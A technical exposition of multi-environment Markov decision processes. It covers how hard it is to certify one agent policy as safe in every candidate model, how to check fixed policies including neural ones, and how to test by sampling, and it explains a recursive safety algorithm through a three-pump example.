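# Certifying one agent policy as safe in every candidate model of its environment, and what it costs to compute

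## The problem, the guarantees one can ask for, and the terms

A multi-environment Markov decision process (MEMDP) is a finite list of probabilistic models, any one of which may describe an agent's environment. The models have the same possible situations and actions but differ in what the actions lead to. One model is correct, but the agent is not told which, and the correct model does not change while the agent acts. The question is whether a single rule of behaviour meets a stated requirement in every model on the list. If one does, whoever deploys the agent can guarantee that it meets the requirement without first finding out which model is correct, provided the correct one is on the list. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically instead of testing for them, have largely worked out how much computation it takes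 to decide whether such a rule exists.

*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced the model with a medical example. A committee has to write treatment guidelines for two populations of patients who respond differently to the same drugs, and doctors cannot diagnose which population a patient belongs to. The guidelines may tell the doctor to react to how the patient is doing, but they have to bring the patient to a good state with high probability in either population. Raskin and Sankur add that even where one could tell the cases apart, designing a separate strategy for each may cost too much. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives other examples of where a set of candidate models can come from. Several domain experts may each describe a system's behavior differently. A robot may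 face a stationary obstacle in an unknown place, which gives one model per place, and someone guessing a fixed password faces one model per possible password.

An older formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), could already express all this. In a POMDP, the agent sees only observations that depend on the state of its environment, not the state itself, and the hidden state can include which model is true. But many questions about POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly on every input. Raskin and Sankur limited the hidden information to which model is true, a fact settled before the first step, and showed that several of the undecidable questions then become decidable.

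### Models, policies and specifications

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions and a transition function $\delta$. For each state $s$ and action $a$, $\delta(s,a)$ is a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution does not depend on earlier states or actions. The support of $\delta(s,a)$ is the set of next states that have non-zero probability. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has non-zero probability, and a history is a finite beginning of a run.

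A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. It may pick at random, so formally it maps each history to a probability distribution over actions. The technical papers mostly say "strategy", and call one that never randomises "pure" or "deterministic". A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Finite-memory policies lie between memoryless policies and those that consult the entire past, and they are the ones an engineer can build. Suilen and colleagues, in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024), describe them as finite-state controllers with a finite set $N$ of memory nodes, a table that gives the action probabilities for each state and node, and a second table that updates the node after every step. A robot that should try the left door, and then the right door if the left is locked, needs an extra node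 to record the failed attempt, unless the state already records it.

A specification is a condition on whole runs. Safety specifications name a set of good states that the run must never leave. Reachability specifications name goal states, at least one of which the run must enter. Requirements that never end, such as that a delivery robot keep returning to its charger, need parity or Rabin conditions. A parity condition assigns each state a whole number, and a run satisfies it if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. If the charger has the number 0 and every other state has 1, a run satisfies the condition exactly when the robot returns to the charger infinitely often. A Rabin condition lists pairs of state sets $(B, C)$, with $C$ inside $B$. A run satisfies it if, for at least one pair, the run eventually stays within $B$ and visits $C$ infinitely often. Both kinds of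 condition can also express safety and reachability if the bad states or the goal states are made into traps that the process never leaves.

An MEMDP is a tuple $(S, A, (\delta_i)_{i \in I})$ with a finite index set $I$. Each $M_i = (S, A, \delta_i)$ is an ordinary MDP and represents one candidate model, which the papers call an "environment". The agent sees the state at every step but never sees $i$. In a single MDP, as Raskin and Sankur recall, some memoryless and deterministic policy is always optimal for safety, reachability and parity, and an algorithm finds it in polynomial time. When there are several candidate models, the history is also evidence about $i$, so an agent that ignores it may discard information it needs.

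### Three pumps and a probe

In a toy example of the problem, a plant has three pumps. One is faulty, and starting it crashes the plant. The agent must start exactly one pump. There are three candidate models, and in model $i$ pump $i$ is faulty.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start pump 1 | crash | done | done |
| Start pump 2 | done | crash | done |
| Start pump 3 | done | done | crash |

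Each model is trivial on its own. In model 1, for example, the agent can safely start pump 2 or pump 3. But every row of the table contains a crash, so every fixed choice fails in one of the models. Extra memory does not help, since the agent has nothing to remember.

Randomising can raise the agent's success probability in its worst model from 0, which is what any fixed choice gives, to ⅔. An agent that starts pump $j$ with probability $p_j$ succeeds with probability $1-p_1$ in model 1, $1-p_2$ in model 2 and $1-p_3$ in model 3. These three probabilities always add up to 2, so no policy can do better than ⅔ in its worst model. An even split achieves ⅔ in every model.

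Now suppose the agent also has a clean probe, a sensor that never errs and that the agent can read before it starts a pump. The probe reads red in model 1 and green in models 2 and 3. The policy "read the probe; on red start pump 2, on green start pump 1" is then safe in all three models. A red reading leaves only model 1, where pump 2 works. A green reading leaves models 2 and 3, and although the agent cannot tell them apart, pump 1 works in both.

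After a green reading, the agent still cannot tell which of two pumps is faulty, but it does not need to. Pump $j$ is safe once the history rules out model $j$, so any reading that rules out a model is enough. Other tasks require more information. In a three-model example from Van der Vegt and colleagues, the agent wins only by naming the true model. It has two questions available. The first separates model 1 from the rest, and the second separates model 3 from the rest, so an agent in model 2 has to ask both.

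A probe reading is an instance of a revealing transition, one that is possible in some candidate models and impossible in others. The candidate models still consistent with the history make up the agent's knowledge set $K$. If action $a$ in state $s$ has just led to state $s'$, the new knowledge set is

$$K' = \{\, i \in K : \delta_i(s,a)(s') > 0 \,\}.$$

The set of models consistent with the history begins as the whole list and can only shrink, since later steps cannot make an impossible history possible again. A red reading reduces it from {1, 2, 3} to {1}, and a green one reduces it to {2, 3}. The update depends only on whether a transition was possible, not on how likely it was. If a reading had probability 0.9 in one model and 0.001 in another, both models would stay in the set.

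### Checking a policy and finding one

Somebody who already has a policy wants to check it. This task splits up neatly. Put a finite-state controller with node set $N$ into candidate model $i$ and no choices remain open: the result is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random among at most $|S| \times |N|$ pairs of state and node. Write $\alpha(s,n,a)$ for the probability that the controller picks action $a$ in state $s$ at node $n$, and $\eta(n,a,s',n')$ for the probability that it then moves to node $n'$. Adapted from the product construction of Suilen and colleagues, the chain goes from $(s,n)$ to $(s',n')$ with probability

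$$\sum_{a \in A} \alpha(s,n,a)\cdot \delta_i(s,a)(s')\cdot \eta(n,a,s',n').$$

We compute the probability that this chain satisfies the specification, then do the same for the next candidate model. For the probe policy, the whole check is to follow three short chains and see that each ends in *done*.

Somebody who has only the models has to find a policy, or establish that there is none. Write $\mathbb{P}_i^\sigma(\Phi)$ for the probability that policy $\sigma$ satisfies specification $\Phi$ in model $i$. For a guarantee with probability 1, the search asks whether

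$$\exists \sigma \;\; \forall i \in I : \;\; \mathbb{P}_i^\sigma(\Phi) = 1.$$

The order of the quantifiers makes the problem hard. If the requirement were "for every $i$ there exists a $\sigma$", one could solve each model separately, which is easy, and the pumps would pass even without the probe. But the requirement is one $\sigma$ for all $i$, and without the probe the pumps fail it. An action that suits model 1 may ruin the agent's chances in model 2, so one cannot solve the models separately.

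Van der Vegt and colleagues further divide the search into deciding whether a suitable policy exists (the decision problem) and producing one (the policy problem). The distinction matters because writing a policy down can take far more memory than a recursive search needs to establish that it exists.

### How strong a guarantee

A policy can work in every candidate model with different degrees of reliability. It meets a specification *surely* if every run it allows, in every candidate model, satisfies the specification. It does so *almost surely* if the satisfying runs have probability 1 in every candidate model, so violating runs may exist but their total probability is 0. A specification can be met *limit-surely* if, for every error $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy meets it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every candidate model. The policy may depend on $\varepsilon$. A *threshold*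 guarantee fixes a probability, say 0.99, and asks for one policy that attains it in every candidate model. Raskin and Sankur let the threshold differ from model to model. For the pumps without a probe, thresholds $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$, none of them above 1, are attainable exactly when they sum to at most 2. A designer can therefore be certain of success in models 1 and 2, but only by accepting a certain crash in model 3.

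The best probability that policies can secure in their least favourable model is the worst-case value,

$$\sup_\sigma \; \min_{i \in I} \; \mathbb{P}_i^\sigma(\Phi).$$

It is ⅔ for the bare pumps and 1 with the probe. A limit-sure guarantee exists exactly when the worst-case value is 1, but the supremum in the formula allows for the possibility that no single policy attains it. (One can also score a policy by its average success under a prior over the models, a more lenient test.)

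In a single MDP with a parity condition, an optimal policy always exists, so whatever one can achieve limit-surely one can also achieve almost surely. With several candidate models, one may be able to achieve an objective limit-surely but not almost surely. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example that uses two decks of cards.

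A player has a standard 52-card deck with one card missing and must identify that card. There are 52 candidate models, one for each card that may be missing. The player can *sample*, which shows the top card, puts it back and shuffles the deck, or *guess* the missing card, which ends the game. A player who never guesses loses. A good policy is to sample until 51 different cards have turned up and then guess the one that has not. This takes about 230 draws on average, by the standard formula for collecting a full set. The policy wins with probability 1, so the guarantee is almost sure. It is not sure, because the same card could come up on every draw forever, and the player would never guess. Such a run is possible although it has probability 0, and Chatterjee and colleagues observe that every policy has a losing run of some kind.

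Suppose instead that the standard deck has one extra card, a second copy of one of the 52, and the player must name the duplicate. Sampling for a long time and naming the most frequent card wins with probability as close to 1 as one likes, so the guarantee is limit-sure. No policy wins with probability exactly 1 in all 52 models. To win at all, the player must guess after some finite history. Every card can turn up in every model, so that history has positive probability in all of them, and the guess is wrong in all but one.

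When a deck is missing a card, drawing the seven of hearts proves that it is not the missing one. That draw is a revealing transition and removes a model from the knowledge set. When a card is duplicated instead, the knowledge set never shrinks, and sampling only changes how likely each model is.

Bordais and Raskin, in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026), use a smaller version of the duplicate game. The deck has three cards of two types, and the duplicated type is drawn with probability ⅔. Guessing from one draw is wrong with probability ⅓, and guessing from the majority of three draws is wrong with probability 7/27, about 26%, so early progress is slow. Raskin and Sankur had earlier shown that if some transition has probability $d_1$ in one model and $d_2$ in another, $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(d_2-d_1)^2$ observations suffice to tell the models apart with an error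 of at most $\varepsilon$. For the three-card deck and an error of 1%, that is 83 draws. In the 53-card deck, the relevant probabilities are 1/53 and 2/53, and the same (rather loose) bound gives about 26,000 draws to separate just two of the 52 candidates.

Unlike sampling, almost-sure guarantees do not rely on the numerical probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that whether a finite-memory policy satisfies a parity condition with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible (the supports). If some cards in the missing-card deck came up a thousand times less often than others, the policy above would still win with probability 1, though it would take longer. An almost-sure certificate therefore remains valid however large the errors in the estimated probabilities, as long as the modeller has correctly listed which transitions are possible; wrongly declaring even one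 impossible can invalidate the certificate.

### Safety by doing nothing

For safety specifications, sure and almost-sure guarantees are equivalent. A run that violates safety enters a bad state after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. So if a policy allows one violating run, its failure probability is above zero. One can therefore analyze random outcomes as if an opponent chose them to make the policy fail.

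No guarantee is stricter than this one, but it can still be worthless. If the pump agent has a *wait* action that leaves the plant unchanged, it can surely satisfy "never crash" in every model by waiting forever, without probing or knowing anything about the pumps. The certificate would be correct, but the policy would do nothing to supply water.

The task must therefore force a choice. The simplest way is to leave waiting out of the model, but the agent could then probe repeatedly instead, so the probe must lead to a state in which the agent can only start a pump. Alternatively, the modeller can ask for reachability. If *done* and *crash* are both traps, a run that reaches *done* has never crashed, so the single condition "reach *done*" also ensures safety. The modeller can also set a deadline by adding a step counter to the state and treating a missed deadline as a bad state, which makes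 the requirement to act part of a safety specification.

Forcing the choice lowers the worst-case value when the agent learns by sampling. In the card game of Bordais and Raskin, each time the player requests another card, there is a probability $\alpha_0$ that they must guess at once. The worst-case value is 1 when $\alpha_0 = 0$ but drops below 1 for any positive $\alpha_0$, because the player may have to guess immediately after the first request, before there is enough evidence to tell the models apart, and later play cannot make up for that.

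### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case time or memory they require grows with the size of the input. For an MEMDP, the input is the written-out list of models. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in that size. For a problem in NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer; Basu and Sabin, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), give Sudoku as an example. PSPACE permits a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. EXPTIME permits time up to 2 raised to a polynomial. Each class contains the one before it. PSPACE contains NP because an algorithm can try every proposed solution in turn, reusing the same memory. EXPTIME contains PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can pass through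 only exponentially many configurations before it repeats one.

P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME, by the time hierarchy theorem of the 1960s. At least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXPTIME must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and if they do, P differs from PSPACE too. An algebraic counterpart of the conjecture was proved in November 2026, but Fortnow cautions in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

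A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, so it is among the hardest in the class. Every known algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case, where "exponential" means 2 raised to some power of the input size. The word has needed defining since October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, must grow at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ in the number $n$ of variables, for some constant $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that beats every such bound but does not run in polynomial time. Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), points out that OpenAI's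 algorithm brings nothing new even for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

Van der Vegt and colleagues show that deciding whether some policy reaches a goal almost surely is PSPACE-complete for MEMDPs, which represent an agent with several candidate models. The same question is EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm in that setting. Ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm for MEMDPs depends on the unproven belief that P and PSPACE differ.

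## Checking a policy that is already fixed

What one has to compute from the Markov chain that a finite-state controller forms with a candidate model depends on the specification.

A graph search is enough to check safety in one model. The search starts from the initial pair of state and memory node, follows every transition of non-zero probability, and marks each new pair it reaches. The policy is safe in that model exactly when no marked pair has a bad state. Almost-sure reachability also depends only on the graph. The policy reaches a goal with probability 1 exactly when every marked pair has a path to a goal.

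Whether a run satisfies a parity or Rabin condition depends only on the states it visits infinitely often. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) recall in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that, in a finite chain, these states form a bottom strongly connected component with probability 1, meaning a set that the run cannot leave and in which every state can reach every other. A parity condition therefore holds with probability 1 exactly when the smallest number in every reachable bottom component is even. For a Rabin condition, each of these components must lie inside $B$ and contain a state from $C$ for at least one listed pair $(B, C)$.

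A threshold guarantee needs actual probabilities. Let $x_v$ be the probability of reaching a goal from pair $v$ in model $i$, and $P_i(v,w)$ the probability of moving from $v$ to $w$. Set $x_v = 1$ at the goals and $x_v = 0$ wherever no path leads to a goal. Every other pair satisfies

$$x_v = \sum_w P_i(v,w)\,x_w,$$

and these linear equations have exactly one solution. (The zeros matter. A pair that loops to itself forever would otherwise have the equation $x_v = x_v$, which any number satisfies.) For parity and Rabin conditions, the good bottom components take the place of the goals.

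A chain has at most $m = |S| \times |N|$ pairs. Building it takes at most about $|A|\,m^2$ operations, searching its graph at most about $m^2$, and solving the equations by ordinary elimination about $m^3$. With one chain per model, the total time is polynomial in the size of the controller and linear in the number of models. With 1,000 states and 10 memory nodes, each model has at most 10,000 equations, which a desktop computer can solve in about a minute, and twenty models take twenty times as long. Adding a model later requires one more chain and leaves the earlier results valid. But the controller may be very large, since some tasks require a number of memory nodes exponential in the number of models.

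### The pump policy and its counterexamples

The probe policy for the three pumps needs only one memory node, because the state already records the reading. Its three chains each consist of a single run:

| Model | Reading | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | start pump 2 | done |
| 2 | green | start pump 1 | done |
| 3 | green | start pump 1 | done |

Now suppose a programmer mistakenly writes "on green start pump 2". The policy still passes in models 1 and 3, but in model 2 the search reaches a crash. The counterexample, which anyone can replay, is the model number and the path: read the probe, see green, start pump 2, crash. A shortest path to a bad state never visits a pair twice, so a safety counterexample needs at most $m$ pairs. It also involves only one model, whereas a proof of safety has to cover all of them.

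If the probe gives the wrong colour 1% of the time, the original policy is no longer safe with probability 1. In model 1, the start satisfies $x_{\text{start}} = 0.99\,x_{\text{red}} + 0.01\,x_{\text{green}}$, with $x_{\text{red}} = 1$ and $x_{\text{green}} = 0$, so the policy succeeds with probability 0.99. The result is the same in model 2, where a false red leads the agent to start the faulty pump. In model 3 the policy always succeeds, since pumps 1 and 2 both work there. The policy therefore meets a threshold of 0.99 in every model, but falls short of 0.995 in models 1 and 2. The crash path in model 1 is enough to show this, because its probability of 0.01 exceeds the permitted error of 0.005. In a larger chain, each failing path may be too improbable to serve as a counterexample by itself. The counterexample is then a set of failing paths whose probabilities add up to more than the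 permitted error.

### When the policy is a program

Engineers usually write a controller as a program, not as a table of memory nodes. A program with $n$ bits of memory can be in $2^n$ memory states, so the chain can have $2^n$ times as many states as the model. With 40 bits, the chain can have about a trillion states for each state of the model.

A checker can store only the current pair instead of the whole chain. It repeatedly guesses a transition and moves to the next pair, and a counter stops the search after $|S| \times 2^n$ steps. The pair and the counter each fit in roughly $n + \log_2|S|$ bits. Savitch's theorem shows that the guessing can be removed by squaring the memory, so checking safety is in PSPACE. The time can still be exponential.

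No known method avoids this in the worst case. Suppose a circuit $C$ maps $n$ bits to $n$ bits and is applied repeatedly, starting from all zeros. Deciding whether the string of all ones ever appears is PSPACE-complete, because one application of $C$ can carry out one step of any machine with polynomial memory. *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) uses a version of this problem under the name "succinct graph reachability". The same problem can be written as a question about a policy in a model with two states, *ok* and *crash*, and two actions, *wait* and *trip*, where *trip* causes the crash. The policy's memory $b$ starts at all zeros. The policy replaces $b$ with $C(b)$ at every step and trips when all its bits are 1, so it is safe exactly when the string of all ones never appears. Checking safety is therefore PSPACE-complete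 even for a deterministic policy in a single model with two states, and all the difficulty comes from the policy's memory.

The difficulty of the check also depends on the form of the program. *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022) gives results for programs whose variables are single bits. Deciding whether such a program can reach a given point is NP-complete if its control flow has no loops, PSPACE-complete if it has loops, and EXPTIME-complete if it can also call procedures. If a policy's random choices play the role of the program's free choices, these results apply to deciding whether a crash has positive probability. In every case the checker can take the candidate models one at a time and reuse its memory, so the number of models still only multiplies the time.

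### Neural-network policies

A neural network policy need not be hard to check if it has no memory and the model's states can be listed. Evaluating the network once in each reachable state gives its action probabilities, which turn the model into an ordinary Markov chain. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) and *COOL-MC* (2026), which concerns the maintenance of a network of bridges, both do this with Storm, a program that computes probabilities in Markov models. Storm can also build the chain as it goes and explore only the parts relevant to the specification. The check does not depend on how the weights were produced. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a large language model writes all the policy network's weights without gradient descent and revises them using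 Storm's feedback until the network satisfies the property.

Policies for robots and vehicles usually act on continuous sensor readings, so their states can't be checked one by one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods for trained policies into step-wise and multi-step ones. A step-wise method checks a single decision, such as whether the network chooses "forward" for any reading within a given distance of the reading an obstacle straight ahead would produce. Even this check is NP-hard, so many tools compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs. If the bound excludes the unsafe action, the property holds. Otherwise the tool splits the range of readings and tries again, which can take exponentially many splits in the worst case.

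Finding the exact set of inputs on which a network errs is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance task called VCAS, while an approximate method, PREMAP, covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

A policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still fail over a whole run, because small errors compound. Multi-step methods follow the policy and its environment together, as the product chain does, but with continuous states they must use outer bounds that grow looser as the horizon lengthens. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for these methods. They also list as an open question whether guarantees should apply to the policy, to the closed loop or to "uncertainty sets over environments", of which a finite list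 of candidate models is one of the simplest.

Recurrent networks carry a hidden state from one step to the next, so they face the full memory problem. Twelve hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers take 384 bits. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) trained recurrent policies to cross grids with obstacles, then measured what share of the hidden states that can arise at a given position make the policy choose a colliding action. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates this share by sampling and uses a classifier to discard hidden states that no real history produces. The baseline uses the same classifier but computes the share exactly.

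| Grid | Hidden units | Exact baseline | RNN-ProVe, with margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 points in 0.03 s |
| 8×8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 points in 0.02 s |
| 16×16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 points in 0.02 s |

The speed is impressive, but the last row does not certify safety, because the true share could be zero or above 3%. The classifier also learns from hidden states that occurred during training, so with several candidate models one would presumably have to collect histories in each. Discarding impossible hidden states is still essential, because sampling on the smallest grid without the classifier gave a figure of 23.87%.

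One can also replace the network with a finite-state controller, which is easier to check. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) proposes extracting such a controller from a trained recurrent network. The polynomial procedure then applies, but it certifies the controller rather than the network, so the engineer has to deploy the controller. Marzari and Marchesini object that such extraction scales exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state.

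Marzari and colleagues regard the problem as open for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The piecewise-linear methods that work for simpler networks do not fit attention, and a transformer policy reads a history of varying length instead of updating a fixed-size memory. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) makes partial progress by unrolling a sequence model's outputs into a Markov chain, pruning improbable branches and bounding the resulting error. However, it models only the generation process, without an environment that responds.

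### Models that one can only sample

Often nobody has the transition probabilities, only a simulator that produces runs. The tester can use those runs to estimate how often the policy fails. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) warns that simulation cannot verify systems that combine chance with open choices, but fixing the policy removes those choices.

Suppose the policy fails with probability at least $p$. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is then at most $(1-p)^n$. To keep the chance of wrongly passing such a policy to $\alpha$ or less, the tester needs

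$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs without a single failure. The number grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$. The first row below is an example from *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests reinforcement-learning policies as black boxes, and the second is from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

| Failure probability to rule out | Confidence | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|
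| 1 in 20 | 90% | 45 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

Sampling alone cannot establish an almost-sure guarantee, because no number of runs can show that the failure probability is exactly zero. Measuring a small failure probability also takes far more runs than ruling out a large one. Hoeffding's inequality, the general-purpose bound that RNN-ProVe uses, requires about 184 million samples to estimate a probability to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence, although sharper bounds exist for rare events.

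With twenty simulators, the tester needs 29,956 failure-free runs in each, or 599,120 in all. The individual tests don't need a stricter standard when there are twenty of them, because the policy has to pass every one. Suppose it is unacceptable in simulator 7. It can then be wrongly certified only if it passes the test in simulator 7, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever happens in the other nineteen. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) credits the principle to Berger (1982). The argument does not require the tests to be independent. If they are independent and the policy is unacceptable in two simulators, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 0.25%, as *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) illustrates for the general case.

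However, good policies often fail the test. A policy that fails once in 100,000 runs in every simulator fails only a tenth as often as the limit allows. It has a 74% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure in one simulator, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so in all twenty. A tester can pass more good policies by allowing a few failures and doing more runs. For instance, allowing one failure per simulator requires about 47,440 runs in each.

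The tester has to choose such a rule in advance. If someone plans 29,956 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,440, the probability of wrongly passing a policy that fails exactly once in 10,000 runs rises from 5% to about 7.6% in that simulator. *CORE-RL* recommends adding runs only while certification still looks feasible, which saves effort but requires bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) combines such bounds with the intersection-union rule, again without dividing $\alpha$ by the number of targets, but notes that the rule does not provide simultaneous confidence intervals for all targets. A tester who wants to publish a list of the simulators in which the policy passed, even if it failed in others, therefore does need a correction. Dividing the 5% by twenty raises the requirement to 59,912 runs per simulator.

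A correction is also necessary when the tester has tried several policies on the same runs and kept one that passed. If ten policies each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing and their results are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 40%. Lowering each policy's chance to 0.5% restores the 5% guarantee, even if the results are not independent, but requires 52,981 runs per simulator. Choosing the policy on one batch of runs and testing only that policy on a fresh batch usually takes less computation. The fresh batch again needs 29,956 runs per simulator.

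### Finite runs and infinite behaviour

A simulated run has to stop at some point. If the specification has a deadline, each run shows whether the policy met it. "Never crash" has no deadline, so a run that ends without a crash doesn't show that the policy meets it. Suppose a policy crashes with a probability of one in a billion at each step. It has a 97% chance of completing 29,956 runs of 1,000 steps each without a crash, but if it keeps running, it will eventually crash with probability 1. Reachability has the opposite problem, since a run that stops before reaching its goal might have reached it later.

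Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, illustrate the problem with two models. In both, one action leads from the starting state to a goal with probability $p$ and another leads to a trap with probability $p$; otherwise nothing happens. The models differ only in which action does which. After $N$ interactions, the chance of having seen either transition is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, which is negligible for any fixed $N$ if $p$ is small enough. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after finitely many interactions only for specifications that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. Testing a fixed policy runs into the same problem. A policy that always takes the first action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 in one model and the trap with probability 1 in the other, but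 when $p$ is small, its finite runs will probably look the same in both.

More information about the model can close the gap. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) lists three kinds of information that earlier methods use: the complete model, the graph of its transitions, or a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on its non-zero transition probabilities. Daca and colleagues use only $p_{\min}$. Suppose a run has taken $r$ steps from each state in a set without leaving the set. If an exit existed, the run would have missed it with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^r$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, about 500 visits to each state give more than 99% confidence that no exit exists, so the tester can stop the run and judge what will recur forever.

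For a policy with memory, the tester has to observe the memory as well as the state, and $p_{\min}$ must also cover the policy's own random choices. If no reliable value of $p_{\min}$ is available, the tester can set a deadline instead, but the certificate then covers the policy only up to that deadline.

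## Finding one policy that succeeds with probability 1 in every model

An algorithm can check a policy against each candidate model separately, but to find a policy it must consider the models together. The search is still manageable because the knowledge set can only shrink. After a revealing transition rules out a model, the agent faces the same problem with fewer models, and an algorithm can solve this smaller problem in advance. Chatterjee and colleagues use this idea to build a short recursive algorithm for safety, which they then extend to parity conditions.

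### Safety

The algorithm takes a list of models and returns the winning states, meaning those from which a single policy is safe in every model on the list. If the list has only one model, the algorithm deletes the bad states, then every action that could lead to a deleted state, then every state with no actions left. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the agent stays safe by choosing only remaining actions.

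With several models, there are five steps:

1. Find every revealing transition. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to $s'$ in some of the models but not in others, and let $K$ be the set of models in which it can.
2. Run the whole algorithm on the shorter list $K$ to find out whether $s'$ is a winning state there.
3. Redirect the transition to a new trap state, which is *win* if $s'$ is winning for $K$ and *lose* if it is not. *Lose* counts as a bad state.
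4. Merge the models into one MDP by taking the union of their supports. In the merged MDP, an action can lead to any state that it can lead to in at least one candidate model.
5. Solve the merged MDP by deletion.

After step 3 the list is in *revealed form*, meaning every revealing transition ends in a trap. Raskin and Sankur introduced this form for two models. With only two models, a revealing transition identifies the true model, so the smaller problem is an ordinary MDP and the recursion goes only one level deep.

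Merging the models without first redirecting the transitions can give the wrong answer. Merging the three pump models with the clean probe directly gives an MDP in which the probe may read red or green, and any pump may crash after either reading. This MDP has no safe policy, although the real problem has one, because it allows runs such as "the probe reads red and pump 2 crashes", which combine a reading from model 1 with a crash from model 2. Such runs cannot occur in revealed form. The first transition that is impossible in some model ends the run in a trap that already accounts for everything that could follow, and all other transitions are possible in every model. A policy that can reach a bad state in the merged MDP therefore fails with positive probability in at least one candidate model.

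### The pumps again

Without the probe, the agent has one decision to make, and every outcome is revealing:

| Transition | Models that allow it | Result in the smaller problem | Redirect to |
|---|---|---|---|
| start pump 1, crash | 1 | already bad | *lose* |
| start pump 1, done | 2 and 3 | safe forever | *win* |
| start pump 2, crash | 2 | already bad | *lose* |
| start pump 2, done | 1 and 3 | safe forever | *win* |
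| start pump 3, crash | 3 | already bad | *lose* |
| start pump 3, done | 1 and 2 | safe forever | *win* |

In the merged MDP, each of the three actions can lead to *lose*. The deletion step removes all three, leaving the starting state without actions, so the algorithm returns that no policy exists.

Now suppose the agent can read the clean probe first. A red reading is possible only in model 1, where starting pump 2 or pump 3 is safe, so the algorithm redirects this transition to *win*. A green reading is possible in models 2 and 3, so the algorithm runs recursively on that pair. Within the pair, starting pump 2 crashes in model 2 and succeeds in model 3. Both outcomes are revealing, so the algorithm redirects them to *lose* and *win* respectively. The same happens for pump 3 with the models exchanged. Pump 1 leads to *done* in both models and reveals nothing. After merging, the deletion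 step removes pumps 2 and 3 but keeps pump 1, so the green state is winning for the pair. Back at the top level, both readings now lead to *win*, and the algorithm returns that a policy exists. The remaining actions give that policy, which is to read the probe, then start pump 2 or 3 on red and pump 1 on green.

### Time and memory

Solving one merged MDP takes time proportional to $|S|^2 \cdot |A|$, and there are at most $2^{|I|}$ different lists of remaining models. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore give a bound of

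$$O\big(|S|^2 \cdot |A| \cdot 2^{|I|}\big).$$

(Forming the unions can add a factor of up to $|I|$.) For 100 states, 4 actions and 10 models, the bound is about 41 million steps. Adding ten more models multiplies the bound by 1,024.

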